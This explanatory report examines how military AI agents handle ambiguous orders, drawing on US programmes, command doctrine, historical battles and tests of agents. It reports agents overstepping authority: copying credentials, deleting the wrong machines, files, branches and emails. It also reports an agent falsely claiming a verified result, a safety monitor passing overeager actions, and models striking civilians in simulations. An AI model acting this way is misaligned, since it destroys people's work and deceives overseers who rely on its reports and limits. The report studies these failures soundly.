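# Asking for Clarification and Escalating to Humans When Military AI Agents Receive Ambiguous Orders

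## What can a military AI agent do with an order it does not fully understand?

A military AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks for an armed force by using software tools or directing other systems. Most recent agents run on a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to read instructions in ordinary English and respond with text, a plan or computer code. An officer can therefore give an agent an order in much the same words they would use with a human subordinate. But orders in ordinary language are often unclear, and the agent, like the subordinate, must then follow the wording, act on a guess about what the commander wants, or ask.

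### What militaries use agents for

Military AI agents may advise or act in staff planning, intelligence, cyber operations and the tasking of drones and sensors. An agent that advises produces something a person reads before anything happens, such as a summary, a draft plan or a list of possible targets. An agent that acts changes something itself, such as by cutting a computer off from a network or sending a drone to a new position. If an advising agent misreads an instruction, the person reading its output has a chance to notice, but an acting agent's mistake may go unnoticed until it has had an effect.

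The best-documented programmes are American. In office and staff work, AI mostly advises. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial language models, opened in December 2025. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) reported that 1.7 million of the department's roughly 3 million personnel had used it by September 2026. Staff have built 100,000 agents on it to help with their own jobs.

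In intelligence and targeting, the main system is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which pulls data and intelligence together for commanders. Its user base doubled during 2026 to more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), and a senior official credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the campaign against Iran. Maven supports human decisions, but at about 340 targets a day, the people who read its advice may not have long to question it. Agents are now entering this work too. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a project for battle management, decision support and targeting (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*). The same month, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) noted continuing concern about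 the power and governance of such software.

Lawrence (2026), in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, reported in October that Army Cyber Command already trains agents in a sandbox, a sealed-off test network, and then lets them work inside the Army's own network while human operators check what they do. The command's head said that so far no agent had strayed, and that the command plans to loosen the guardrails step by step. Another Army effort, Project Griffin, would go faster. Lawrence (2026), in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*, described planned agents that read feeds from network sensors and carry out defensive actions automatically.

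Plain-language orders come closest to physical force when they direct drones. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley, opened a prize challenge worth up to $100 million for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. According to DIU (2026), this software turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into commands that machines execute. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) describes a related experiment that month, in which one lead drone and three attack drones hit three simulated tanks. One person picked the targets and left the details to the software. The orchestrator is still in development. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) relayed a progress announcement on 19 November, but the Pentagon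 will publish the results only when the challenge ends. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports an internal plan to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under a single headquarters, with a first working capability by October 2027.

### An order with two readings

An *ambiguous order* has two or more reasonable readings that would lead to different actions. Many loosely worded orders are not ambiguous in this sense, because every reasonable reading leads to the same action.

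Suppose an agent directs several surveillance drones and armed ground vehicles around a river crossing. A friendly convoy is approaching, and the commander sends the agent one line: "Keep the bridge clear until the convoy is across."

- *Reading A*: watch the bridge and turn traffic away.
- *Reading B*: stop vehicles by force.

A commander could reasonably mean either. The difference may not show at first, because the agent watches the road under both readings and most drivers will turn around when they see an armed vehicle blocking it. If a truck keeps coming, the agent continues warning the driver and reports the truck under Reading A, but opens fire under Reading B. The truck may be carrying explosives or a family who did not understand the signal, and the order does not cover either case.

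The scenario is invented, but it uses a realistic kind of order. According to Breaking Defense, the guidance for companies in the orchestrator challenge includes "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left" as a command the software must handle. That command is fairly clear, but another sample order is to hold position and save battery "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo", which leaves unclear what counts as a threat and what the craft should do once one has crossed.

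### Where the doubt comes from

Unclear wording is the most familiar source of doubt about an order. "Clear" might mean clear of enemy fighters, civilian traffic, or everything that moves. "Across" might mean that the first vehicle of the convoy has crossed or that the last one has.

Missing details cause a different difficulty, because defining the words in the order does not supply them. The bridge order does not cover force, ambulances, or how far from the bridge the agent should stop people. The commander may have left these out because the answers seemed obvious, or may never have thought about them. In the second case, there is no intention for the agent to recover, and somebody has to make a new decision.

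Two clear orders can also conflict. Suppose a higher headquarters has already told the same agent to keep every crossing open to refugees. The agent cannot obey both orders. A single order can also contain a conflict. Strachan's *Team Players*, a February 2026 article on plain-language control of unmanned craft, quotes an example from DIU: "Shadow that vessel at twenty kilometers and avoid radar exposure." If the vessel's radar reaches further than twenty kilometres, the agent may have to disobey one part of the order to follow the other.

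Finally, an order can become ambiguous when circumstances change. Suppose the convoy takes another route. The wording is still clear, but the condition that ends the task will never be met, so an agent that follows the wording will hold the bridge indefinitely. The order could then mean either "carry on as written" or "stop, because the reason has gone".

Who can settle the doubt depends on its source. The person who gave the order can explain an unclear word or supply a missing detail. Conflicting orders from two commanders usually need someone with authority over both. If the situation has changed since the order was given, the commander may not know, so the agent has to report the change when it asks "Should I continue?" Otherwise the answer would be useless.

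### Why ordinary language leaves gaps

In *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a paper from the Australian Army Research Centre, Freestone (2026) attributes unclear orders to natural language rather than to the commander. The paper compares systems of communication by how complex their commands can be, how ambiguous those commands are, and how much outside information the receiver needs to follow them. English and programming languages can both express very complex commands. But in a programming language, each symbol has one meaning, and the programmer must spell out beforehand everything the machine will need. English speakers leave most of that out and rely on the listener to fill it in from the surroundings, earlier conversation and shared culture.

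Freestone takes one example from the psychologist Steven Pinker: Ralph is an elephant, and elephants have tusks. Any reader concludes that Ralph has his own tusks rather than sharing a set with the rest of the species, though that does not strictly follow from the sentences. The bridge order also depends on an unstated inference. Taken literally, it is impossible to carry out, because a bridge with a convoy on it is not clear, so the convoy could never begin to cross. Human listeners exempt the convoy without noticing. An agent must make that exemption too, and then work out which others the commander would have made.

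Armies have long used fixed vocabularies, standard formats for orders, and readback, in which the receiver repeats the message to the sender, to address this weakness. Freestone argues that these measures reduce ambiguity but cannot remove it, partly because orders leave out some of what a commander intends. For example, the wish to avoid casualties is so widely shared that nobody writes it down. Soldiers absorb it in training, but an agent has it only if its training or instructions happened to supply it.

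A formal command language would close many of these gaps. Engineers have worked on battle management languages, whose expressions a computer can interpret in only one way. The bridge order might then become a form with fields for the location, the vehicles that may pass, the permitted level of force and the condition that ends the task. If the commander left the level of force blank, an omission that is easy to miss in English, the system would reject the order.

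Strict input formats are less flexible and harder to use than ordinary language. Freestone notes that people value language models because they can use them without learning a syntax, and that strict formats come close to making every user learn to program. A commander under fire would have to fill in boxes, and the form could hold only the distinctions its designers had foreseen. If a ferry beside the bridge suddenly mattered, there might be no field for it. A form also doesn't guarantee precision, since "bridge status: clear" is no better than the original sentence until somebody defines "clear". The orchestrator programme has chosen plain language over forms. The general in charge of the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group told DIU that people should command machines that way, "not by clicking through menus or programming behaviors".

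Conventional software does nothing with a command that breaks its rules, but a language model, as Freestone points out, produces some response to any input. A gap in an order therefore no longer stops the machine. Strachan notes that robots need precise tasking, while language models tend to fill in gaps and make assumptions. Freestone also quotes a complaint from older programming research that a computer could neither infer meaning from context nor hold a conversation to clear up a misunderstanding. A language model can do both, so its designers have to decide when it should infer what an order means and when it should ask.

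Freestone recommends that the Australian Army keep language-model agents to low-stakes work away from operations, bar them from issuing orders, and have them paraphrase the user's intent or ask clarifying questions as a minimum safeguard. The American programmes have already gone well beyond the first limit. Freestone argues convincingly that better models will not make English unambiguous. This is a weaker reason to keep agents out of operations, because human subordinates also receive orders in ambiguous English and armies still function. Freestone's answer is that humans belong to a network of trust, obligation and punishment, and that nobody can court-martial an agent. That is a serious objection about who answers for a mistake, but it leaves open whether an agent that checks its understanding would make more mistakes than a lieutenant.

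### The possible responses

Faced with the truck on the approach road, the agent could respond in any of these ways:

- *Literal compliance* means doing what the words say, whatever their purpose. The order was to keep the bridge clear, the truck would make it not clear, and so the agent keeps the truck off by whatever means it has. Strict attention to the wording can lead straight to Reading B, even though the commander never mentioned force.
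- *Intent inference* means acting on the best estimate of what the commander wants, even where the wording differs. The agent might reason that the point is to get the convoy over safely, and advise the convoy to wait while the truck passes. Armies ask something similar of people under mission command, the doctrine of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaving them to decide how. They often supply a *commander's intent*, a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired end state, to guide the estimate.
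- *Clarification* is a question to the person who gave the order, to settle which reading that person meant.
- A *halt* suspends the doubtful action and need not suspend anything else. The agent holds its fire while the drones keep watching and the ground vehicles keep blocking the road.
- *Escalation* passes the decision to a human with the authority to make it, who may not be the person who gave the order. If the convoy commander has no power to authorise force against civilian vehicles, a question to that commander will not settle the matter.
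- *Refusal* means declining to carry out the order and reporting that. It fits an order that is unlawful, or outside the agent's permissions, on every reasonable reading. Where only one reading is unlawful, the agent has grounds to rule that reading out and may still need to ask about the rest.

An agent will often combine several of these responses. Asking about the truck makes little sense unless the agent also holds its fire while it waits. Similarly, if a weapon cannot complete an engagement as its commander intended, US Directive 3000.09 requires it to end the engagement or obtain further input from its operator.

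### Asking as a middle path

Literal compliance relies on the wording of an order, and intent inference relies on the agent's estimate of what the commander wants. In both, the agent settles the doubt alone, and the commander learns which reading it chose by watching what happens, although the two approaches are usually presented as opposites. Clarification lies between them because the agent neither treats the wording as final nor substitutes its own estimate. It also lies between going ahead and refusing, because the agent keeps working on the task and holds back only the part in doubt.

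Asking for clarification takes judgement. The agent must infer enough about the commander's intent to see that the order has a second reading, that the difference matters, and that the commander would not find the answer obvious. A commander can answer "If a vehicle ignores the warnings, do I hold fire and report, or stop it by force?" in one word, but "Please clarify the order" leaves the commander to work out what is unclear. The agent can continue much of its work while it waits, because watching the road and turning drivers back are right under both readings.

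Asking also has drawbacks. Freestone concedes that this kind of back-and-forth slows everything down and may lead a system to refuse legitimate requests along with bad ones. Some of the people who want agents also want fewer questions. Breaking Defense wrote that the orchestrator would have to adapt its plan to new information "without freezing up and asking the human for new instructions", and the challenge guidance warns that links to the human may drop in and out. An agent that asks therefore also needs a *fallback*, which is what it does if no answer arrives in time. At the bridge, if the radio is silent and the truck is still coming, the fallback has to be one of the other responses on the list, and somebody has to choose it before the order goes out.

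## What do human soldiers do with an unclear order?

Armies expect soldiers to settle most doubts about an order before an operation begins. If a new doubt arises during the operation, they expect a subordinate to report it when there is time and otherwise to act on the commander's purpose.

### Acting on the commander's purpose

The U.S. Army's main publication on command, *ADP 6-0* (2019), bases mission command on the view that war is too chaotic for any plan to cover. No one person knows enough to make every important decision in combat, and the subordinate at the scene often understands the situation better than headquarters does.

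Each order includes the commander's intent. Under joint doctrine, which covers all the US services, its purpose is to let subordinates act without further orders when the plan fails. It should be no longer than a brief paragraph, and soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it. It also limits what subordinates may do on their own initiative.

According to the same publication, subordinates should report the new situation and recommend a course of action if time permits. If they cannot reach the commander, or an opportunity is about to pass, they must depart from orders that no longer fit. If they are unsure whether to call or act, they should act, provided they can stay within the intent. The publication quotes a 1941 Army manual stating that inaction would bring harsher censure than an error of judgement. It also describes a compromise that takes very little of the commander's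 time, in which subordinates report what they are about to do and then do it unless the commander forbids it.

This preference for action assumes that the subordinate knows the commander's intent and is unsure only about the plan. In the earlier bridge example, the agent does not know whether the commander wants force used against a truck that ignores warnings. The agent is therefore unsure about the intent itself, so the rule does not authorise it to open fire.

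Mission command grew out of Prussian practice. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, wanted commanders to issue only the most essential orders and leave tactical details to subordinates. The British Army also uses mission command, and teaches its officers to ask "Has the situation changed?" as part of a routine for analysing a mission. If it has, the officer works out whether the order still serves the superior's purpose. If not, and there is time, the officer goes back to the superior. American doctrine also calls for this alertness, but the British routine makes it a standing check. An agent using that check would notice that it no longer needed to guard a bridge because the convoy had taken another route.

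### Most questions come before the fighting

A subordinate who has just received an order normally gives a *confirmation brief*, which repeats the order back in the subordinate's own words. According to Marine Corps University's *8-23 Brief Purpose*, the commander learns from it how the subordinate understands the intent, the unit's task and purpose, and the way its mission relates to those of other units. The brief tests the commander's wording as much as the subordinate's attention. Chief Executive's *I Don’t Know What I’ve Said Until You Tell Me What You've Heard*, an essay by an officer who led an 850-soldier task force in Iraq, makes this point in its title.

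The *backbrief* comes later, once the subordinate has made a plan. According to the U.S. Army's 2014 staff manual, *FM 6-0*, which the Army has since replaced, subordinates explain their actions from the start of the mission to the finish. This can expose an ambiguity that a confirmation brief would miss. An officer at the bridge could repeat "keep it clear until the convoy is across" perfectly, and the commander would hear nothing wrong. If the officer then said in the backbrief, "we will fire on any vehicle that ignores two warnings", the commander could object.

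Staffs can also send a *request for information*, a formal question to a higher or neighbouring headquarters about something they need to know for planning. These requests suit preparation better than combat, because another staff may need time to find the answer.

The last check is usually a rehearsal, which the 2014 manual calls the final opportunity for subordinates to find and fix unresolved problems. *Synchronizing Operations in Time, Space, Purpose* (Fawley, 2025) describes rehearsals in the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, which conducts more than 24 a year. Officers gather around a map or a model of the terrain. The intelligence officer plays the enemy commander and announces a move, and each officer with a part in the response explains what their unit would do. Fawley reports that a detailed rehearsal can make up for many faults in a rushed or incomplete order. Units already in contact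 with the enemy hold a shorter version, sometimes in a garage or a dry riverbed.

All of this takes time that a unit may not have. The U.S. Army's *An Approach to Rapid Company and Platoon Planning* (2025) warns that junior leaders may have to plan in one or two hours, without sleep and with incomplete information about the enemy. Backbriefs need the fewest resources of any rehearsal and are often the only kind a hurried unit can manage.

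The U.S. Army's command doctrine reprints an exchange of letters from the American Civil War. On 4 April 1864, Ulysses S. Grant told William T. Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's army and damage the Confederacy's resources, but let him decide how. Grant also asked to see Sherman's plan as early as possible. Sherman replied on 10 April with a plan and a promise to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against the other Union armies. Grant could therefore check how Sherman meant to use his wide freedom before the campaign began.

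### The law on doubtful orders

American service members can face prosecution for disobeying a lawful order or obeying an unlawful one. The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025) reprints the main rules. Under the Defense Department's Law of War Manual, troops must refuse clearly illegal orders to violate the law of war, such as an order to fire on shipwrecked people. They need not check other orders for questionable points of legality, and may presume an order lawful unless they specifically know otherwise. The Manual for Courts-Martial makes obedience to orders a defence unless the accused knew the order was unlawful, or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known.

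According to a Lawfare article on the duty to refuse, most problematic orders fall into shades of grey, where the presumption of lawfulness favours obedience. The Law of War Manual says that nobody should read an order as implicitly authorising a violation of the law of war. An order to "keep the bridge clear" therefore cannot authorise firing on people the agent knows to be harmless civilians. The rule helps less with a truck whose contents nobody knows, because whether force would be lawful depends on facts the order does not supply.

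*Prevention of War Crimes*, an undated Army legal training text, goes further and says that troops who receive unclear orders "must insist on clarification". According to the text, the superior will normally explain that they never intended a crime. If the superior instead insists on an illegal order, the soldier must disobey and report it to the next commander up, the military police or a military lawyer. Asking for clarification also makes it harder for the superior to blame vague wording afterwards.

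As an article in War on the Rocks points out, soldiers cannot refuse a lawful order because they think it is tactically unwise. If such an order rests on a misunderstanding, asking about it may be the only way to stop it.

### Balaclava: a question to the wrong person

On 25 October 1854, during the Crimean War, Lord Raglan watched the battle of Balaclava from high ground above the valley. Russian troops on a nearby ridge seemed to be removing guns they had captured that morning. Raglan sent his cavalry commander, Lord Lucan, a written order to "advance rapidly to the front" and "try to prevent the enemy carrying away the guns". The order did not identify the guns, and Lucan could not see the ones on the ridge from the valley floor. He could see a Russian battery at the far end of the valley, with more Russian guns on both sides of the approach.

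By the usual account, Lucan demanded to know which guns the order meant, and the messenger, Captain Louis Nolan, waved an arm and replied that there was the enemy and there were the guns. Lucan took this to mean the battery at the end of the valley. Lord Cardigan, who commanded the Light Brigade, pointed out the danger, but Lucan answered that they had no choice but to obey. About 670 horsemen charged, and roughly 110 of them died.

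A better guess at Raglan's intent might have saved the Light Brigade. Raglan had earlier ordered the cavalry to advance and recover the heights with infantry support, and he later argued that Lucan should have read the two orders together. Lucan could also have asked Raglan what he meant, though the order was marked "Immediate" and a rider might have needed half an hour to climb the heights and return. The Russians might have taken the guns away by then, but losing a few guns would have done far less harm than the charge did. Lucan would have had to include what he could see, because Raglan, looking down from above, may not have realised that Lucan's view was different. He could have asked, "The only guns in view are at the end of the valley. Do you mean those?"

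Historians still argue over whom to blame. In his dispatch, Raglan blamed Lucan for misunderstanding the order, while Lucan blamed the order and the messenger, Nolan. Nolan died in the first minutes of the charge, after riding across the front of the brigade. The Victorian historian Alexander Kinglake thought Nolan was trying to turn the brigade towards the ridge, but others think he was only urging it on. If Kinglake was right, Nolan knew which guns Raglan meant, and a calmer conversation with Lucan could have prevented the disaster. If Nolan had also misunderstood the order, Lucan could have got the right answer only from Raglan.

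### Gettysburg: an answer that repeated the problem

On 1 July 1863, the first day of the battle of Gettysburg, Confederate troops drove Union forces through the town and onto Cemetery Hill. Robert E. Lee instructed Richard Ewell, one of his corps commanders, to take the hill "if practicable". Lee wrote in his later report that Ewell was also to avoid a general engagement until the rest of the army arrived. Ewell could read the instruction as an order to attack unless that was impossible, or as permission to attack only if he could do it with few losses. His men were tired, and he had reports of Union troops approaching on his flank. He did not attack, and Union forces held the hill for the rest of the battle, which they won.

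Lee was close enough to answer a question that afternoon, and Ewell contacted him. According to the staff officer who carried the message, Ewell wanted support on his right for an attack. Lee replied that he had no troops to send but still wanted the hill if possible. Ewell now knew he would get no reinforcements, but the original order was still unclear. He might have learned more by asking which of Lee's two wishes took priority: "If taking the hill means starting a general battle tonight, do you still want it?"

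Whether a clearer answer would have changed the battle depends on whether Ewell could have taken the hill. Douglas Southall Freeman, in *Lee's Lieutenants* (1942–44), faulted Ewell for indecision. Edwin Coddington, in *The Gettysburg Campaign* (1968), held Lee responsible, since he was nearby and could have ordered the attack outright. Ewell's defenders add that the Union had thousands of men and plenty of artillery on the hill. If they are right, "if practicable" worked as intended, because it left the decision to the officer who could see the ground, and he decided sensibly.

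Ewell had taken over the corps only weeks earlier, after Stonewall Jackson's death. Historians often suggest that Jackson would have treated the same words as a firm order to attack. He had fought under Lee long enough to know fairly well what Lee meant by a vague phrase, while Ewell had not had that time with Lee as a corps commander.

### Can an agent be a subordinate?

Nichols (2026), a US Air Force cyber officer, argues in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* that officers should command AI agents in the same way, treating them as subordinates. Officers should test agents on particular missions, give them a commander's intent, and trust them to act on it when they lose contact. The orders would set abort criteria and escalation thresholds, which would answer some of the agent's questions in advance.

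The evidence for this is thin. Nichols runs dozens of agents at home to look for underpriced computer hardware, and their failures cost only the owner's money. Nichols admits that results from a basement do not carry over to combat, and wants the military to begin with small pilot programs in intelligence and cyber operations and to stop short of physical force. The proposal therefore does not support letting an agent decide alone whether to fire on the truck.

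Mission command also depends on conditions that a new agent may not meet. The U.S. Army tells commanders to decide how much freedom to allow based on factors that include a unit's training, the level of trust and shared understanding, and the task's legal or ethical ambiguity. Soldiers build that trust through years of shared schooling and experience. They also tend to be competent in predictable ways, so an officer who can plan a river crossing can presumably read a map. A commander cannot safely infer from an agent's success at a hard task that it will understand a simple order. Nichols reports that one recent model completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, yet failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved.

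More shared training might help. An article on The Cove, a professional development site for the Australian Army, imagines an agent that trains with one officer for years and learns how that officer thinks. Even so, the agent only advises, and the officer remains responsible. The article also raises the question of what should happen if the officer dies and a successor inherits an agent fitted to someone else. It could be more common for the officer to stay and the software to change. The new model might then interpret a phrase differently from the old one, which had read it correctly, much as Jackson and Ewell may have interpreted "if practicable" differently.

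Accountability does not carry over to agents either. A soldier who misreads an order may lose a career or go to prison, and so has a personal reason to check. Nichols, like Freestone, accepts that nobody can punish an agent, and concludes that the commander must bear the whole risk. That gives the agent no reason of its own to ask. But fear and pride can also keep soldiers from asking. Lucan, faced with an impatient messenger and an order marked "Immediate", did not ask Raglan to clarify. An agent need not have that problem if its developers have trained it to ask.

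The duty to refuse is harder to reproduce. Nichols recommends that engineers remove the refusals that commercial developers train into their models, then retrain the models on the law of war and have officials test them before a unit uses them. This is sensible because a model that declines ordinary military work is useless to an army. But the law relies on soldiers to refuse clearly illegal orders, and an agent without its original refusals can be relied on to do the same only if the retraining works. Nichols acknowledges that the removal is imprecise.

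The confirmation brief transfers more easily to AI agents. Freestone suggests that an agent paraphrase the user's intent, which is effectively a confirmation brief, and a language model can produce one in seconds. A backbrief would tell the commander more, because an agent can fluently paraphrase "keep the bridge clear" without revealing what it will do about the truck. The agent should therefore describe its planned actions, including what it would do if a driver ignored the warnings.

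Even this check weakens when the subordinates are copies of one model. When several officers brief a commander on the same order, their different readings can show that the order is unclear. Copies of one model may all misread it in the same way, and their agreement would make the order look clear. Nichols makes the broader point that one soldier's bad day does not spread to a thousand others, whereas a fault in shared software can. At Balaclava, Cardigan saw the danger and objected, though Lucan overruled him. A commander who wants a comparable objection from a group of agents should get at least one backbrief from a person or a different model.

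## What goes wrong when an agent obeys the wording or guesses the purpose?

An agent that does not ask about an unclear order must either follow its wording or guess its purpose. Good arguments support both approaches, and both have failed in practice. Most of the recorded failures involve coding agents, which write and run software for civilian users, and the harm was usually destroyed data. These failures show how language models misread instructions, but not how often a military agent would do the same.

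### The case for following the wording

Literal compliance is predictable. Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* quotes researchers who point out that a drone following waypoints "cannot misinterpret an instruction". If someone enters the wrong coordinates, the drone flies to the same wrong place every time, so testers can find the fault and investigators can trace it to whoever typed the numbers. Responsibility is also clearer when an agent does exactly what an order says, because the person who wrote the order answers for the result. After Balaclava, Raglan and Lucan could blame each other because Lucan had needed to interpret the order.

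Precise wording can restrain language models as well. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 500 harmless scenarios in which an agent could finish its task without touching anything off limits, and tested four agent products on them. In one comparison, they gave Anthropic's Claude Code the same tasks with and without a passage stating what it was allowed to do. Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of the tasks without the passage and in none with it.

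Such a passage works only if its author foresees where the agent might go wrong. The commander at the bridge could have added "do not fire on vehicles", but a commander who had thought of that would not have given an ambiguous order. Qu and colleagues also argue that an agent given the passage checks its actions against the text and stops working out the limits for itself. Its good behaviour may then not carry over to orders that don't state the limits.

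### When the wording is met and the purpose is lost

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes incidents that an automated monitor detected while the company's staff were using GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, a user asked the agent to keep a data pipeline running. When a job could not read its files in the cloud, the agent searched hidden folders for saved login credentials, copied them to another machine and restarted the job. These actions fitted the wording of the request, but the user had not authorised the agent to find and move credentials.

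In another incident, the agent wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation. Its script had assigned the expected answer rather than deriving it from the integral, so nobody had learned whether the equation was right. According to the monitor, the agent knew it had not done the calculation. A military agent could do similar damage if it logged an unchecked route as checked because its orders called for a checked route.

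OpenAI attributes this kind of behaviour partly to the model assuming that an action is allowed unless the user has explicitly and unambiguously forbidden it. The company says such incidents remain rare, though more common than with the previous model. At the bridge, an agent that makes this assumption could take an order that doesn't mention shooting as permission to shoot.

These cases also weaken the argument that literal obedience makes an agent predictable. A waypoint drone is predictable because it accepts only a few commands, each with one effect. A language model told to "keep the pipeline running" must choose how to do it. The wording barely narrows that choice, so telling the model to follow its orders literally will not make it as predictable as the drone.

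### The case for acting on the purpose

Inferring intent saves time. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) explains that Anthropic's coding agent no longer asks users to approve every command by default because human review becomes the bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel. A second program now checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look harmful. An officer supervising a dozen agents would face a similar bottleneck, with less time to deal with it.

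An agent that infers intent can also keep working after losing contact. If the convoy changes route while the radio is jammed, an agent that understands the purpose can move to where the convoy needs it, as a human subordinate would be expected to do under mission command.

However, the agents most likely to lose contact may be the worst at guessing. A jammed vehicle cannot consult a large model in a distant data centre, so it must rely on a model that fits on board. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 tactical scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, scoring the quality of each decision from 0 to 1. The best large model averaged 0.84, while three small models running on a gaming laptop scored between 0.17 and 0.22. The small models' recommendations complied with the law of war in only 31% to 38.5% of the situations that tested it, compared with 92% for the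 best large model. When the researchers compressed the small models further, as engineers might to fit them onto a drone, compliance fell to between 7.5% and 14.5%.

The researchers ran these tests in early 2026, and newer small models are probably better. But a data centre will always be able to run a larger model than a drone can. Good results from a large model in a headquarters are therefore weak evidence that a smaller one should be allowed to act on its own guesses in the field.

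### Confident misreading

OpenAI's account also contains the clearest example of a bad guess. A user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on shared hardware. When the agent looked in one part of the system and could not find them, it picked three other machines without asking, shut down their running programs and forcibly removed working files. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be gone, and stopped only when the user objected.

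The missing names were plain evidence to the agent that something was wrong. It could have settled the matter by asking, "I can't find those three machines here. Are they somewhere else?" A military agent would make the equivalent mistake if it failed to find three named vehicles and struck three others parked nearby.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives similar examples from the company's incident log. One user said "cancel my job" on a shared computing cluster, and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Another user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work in a software project and can exist on both the user's computer and a shared server. The user may have meant only the local branches, but the agent set about deleting branches on the server. The order was ambiguous in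 the strict sense, and the agent chose the reading that was harder to undo.

Agents can settle some doubts by checking the available information instead of asking, but they often fail to do so. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tested coding agents on tasks that required them to read certain files before acting. In code-writing tasks, agents skipped or misread those files in 21.67% to 33.33% of cases. In tasks that involved operating a computer system, the figure reached 98.5% in the worst case. The agents still appeared to complete their work, so a supervisor who checked only the outcome would have missed the problem.

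### Exceeding the agent's authority

An agent can understand the purpose of an order and still lack the authority to pursue it by the means it chooses. Anthropic calls acting without that authority "overeager" and distinguishes it from honest mistakes, in which the agent misunderstands what an action will affect. The bridge commander wants the convoy to cross safely, and shooting at the truck might help, but the commander may not have authorised the shooting or even have the power to do so.

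*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), another test of coding agents, offers a useful way to spot overstepping, which is to ask whether a careful, competent agent could have completed the task without causing the harm. A request to delete temporary files covers the files a program generated, but not unrelated files in the same folder. The same question would work at the bridge if blocking the road were enough to stop the truck.

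That judgement is hard to automate. Anthropic's checking program compares the agent's proposed actions with the user's messages to determine whether the user authorised them. It let through 17% of 52 real examples of overeager behaviour. In most of the failures that Anthropic examined, the program correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. In one example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the program treated this as consent to overwrite the project's shared history. The sample is small, but a military checker could fail in the same way if it correctly flags opening fire as dangerous but treats "keep the bridge clear" as permission to do it.

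The software around a model also affects how often it oversteps. Qu and colleagues found rates of 0.2% to 4.5% for OpenHands, a product that asks before continuing, and 5.4% to 27.7% for the three more permissive products. The rate for a single Anthropic model ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product. A military buyer therefore learns little from testing the model alone.

Even an explicit instruction to ask first can fail. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an agent that deleted emails belonging to a safety director at Meta, although she had told it to wait for her approval. She believed the agent lost that instruction when it summarised a long conversation to save space. An agent could lose a restriction that a commander gives at the start of a long operation in the same way, unless the system stores the restriction where summarising cannot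 remove it.

### The same mistake many times over

Copies of a model can repeat the same error on unconnected machines. In July 2026 several users reported that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted their files. According to Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), in most cases the model had tried to change a setting so that it could create a temporary folder, and had mistakenly deleted the user's home folder, which holds their personal files. This mostly happened when users had given it full access and switched off the usual protections. The fault was in carrying out a task and did not involve ambiguous orders.

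Different AI products can also make the same mistake. Qu and colleagues casually asked four of them to tidy a folder containing two project files, two junk files and an old-looking file that was the only copy of some important passwords. Three of the four deleted the passwords. This result suggests that a second model checking the first one's reading of a commander's order could easily make the same assumption, so a person is a safer check.

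### Simulated military decisions

Researchers have also tested language models directly on military decisions. Most of these experiments measure general judgement, because they give the models clear instructions and facts.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested three models in 90 simulated air conflicts. In each run, one model controlled six fictional countries for 14 turns, choosing up to three actions per turn from a list of 30 that ranged from diplomatic messages to air strikes. All three models sometimes attacked purely civilian targets, which were a commercial airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city. Gemini 2.5 did so in 16.7% of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third, and Llama 3.1 in 66.7%. For strikes on civilian targets and on dual-use ones such as ports and power stations, the average estimated civilian casualties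 rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

Half of the available actions were strikes, which Drinkall concedes may have encouraged aggression. The models are now old, and there was no human group for comparison. The simulation also did not include uncertain information, so it did not test how a model handles an ambiguous order. The results are still relevant because an agent that infers intent uses its own judgement to fill the gaps in an order, and each of these models chose to strike a civilian target in some of its runs.

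Li and colleagues came closer to testing ambiguity, although their experiment made the intelligence uncertain, not the order. They removed parts of each scenario or replaced them with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources. With 40% of the information missing, the best model's score fell from 0.84 to 0.74, and with 60% missing it fell to 0.52. Contradictions lowered the score more, to 0.48 at the 40% level. The models did not reliably become more cautious or ask for clarification. If details about terrain and civilians were missing, they often just compared troop numbers. When reports conflicted, they tended to pick one and ignore the other.

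Any planner would do worse with half the facts missing, and this study had no human comparison either. Its scoring gave points for choosing targets, allocating forces, timing and protecting troops, but none for asking a good question. A sample prompt told the model it must draft a detailed course of action. The results therefore show what models do under pressure to produce a plan, and a model allowed to ask questions might have done better.

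In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 recent models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The scenarios varied in chance of success, public support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost. This too was a test of general judgement. The chance of success most influenced 17 of the models, which came from 13 developer families, so models from rival companies can share a leaning as well as a mistake.

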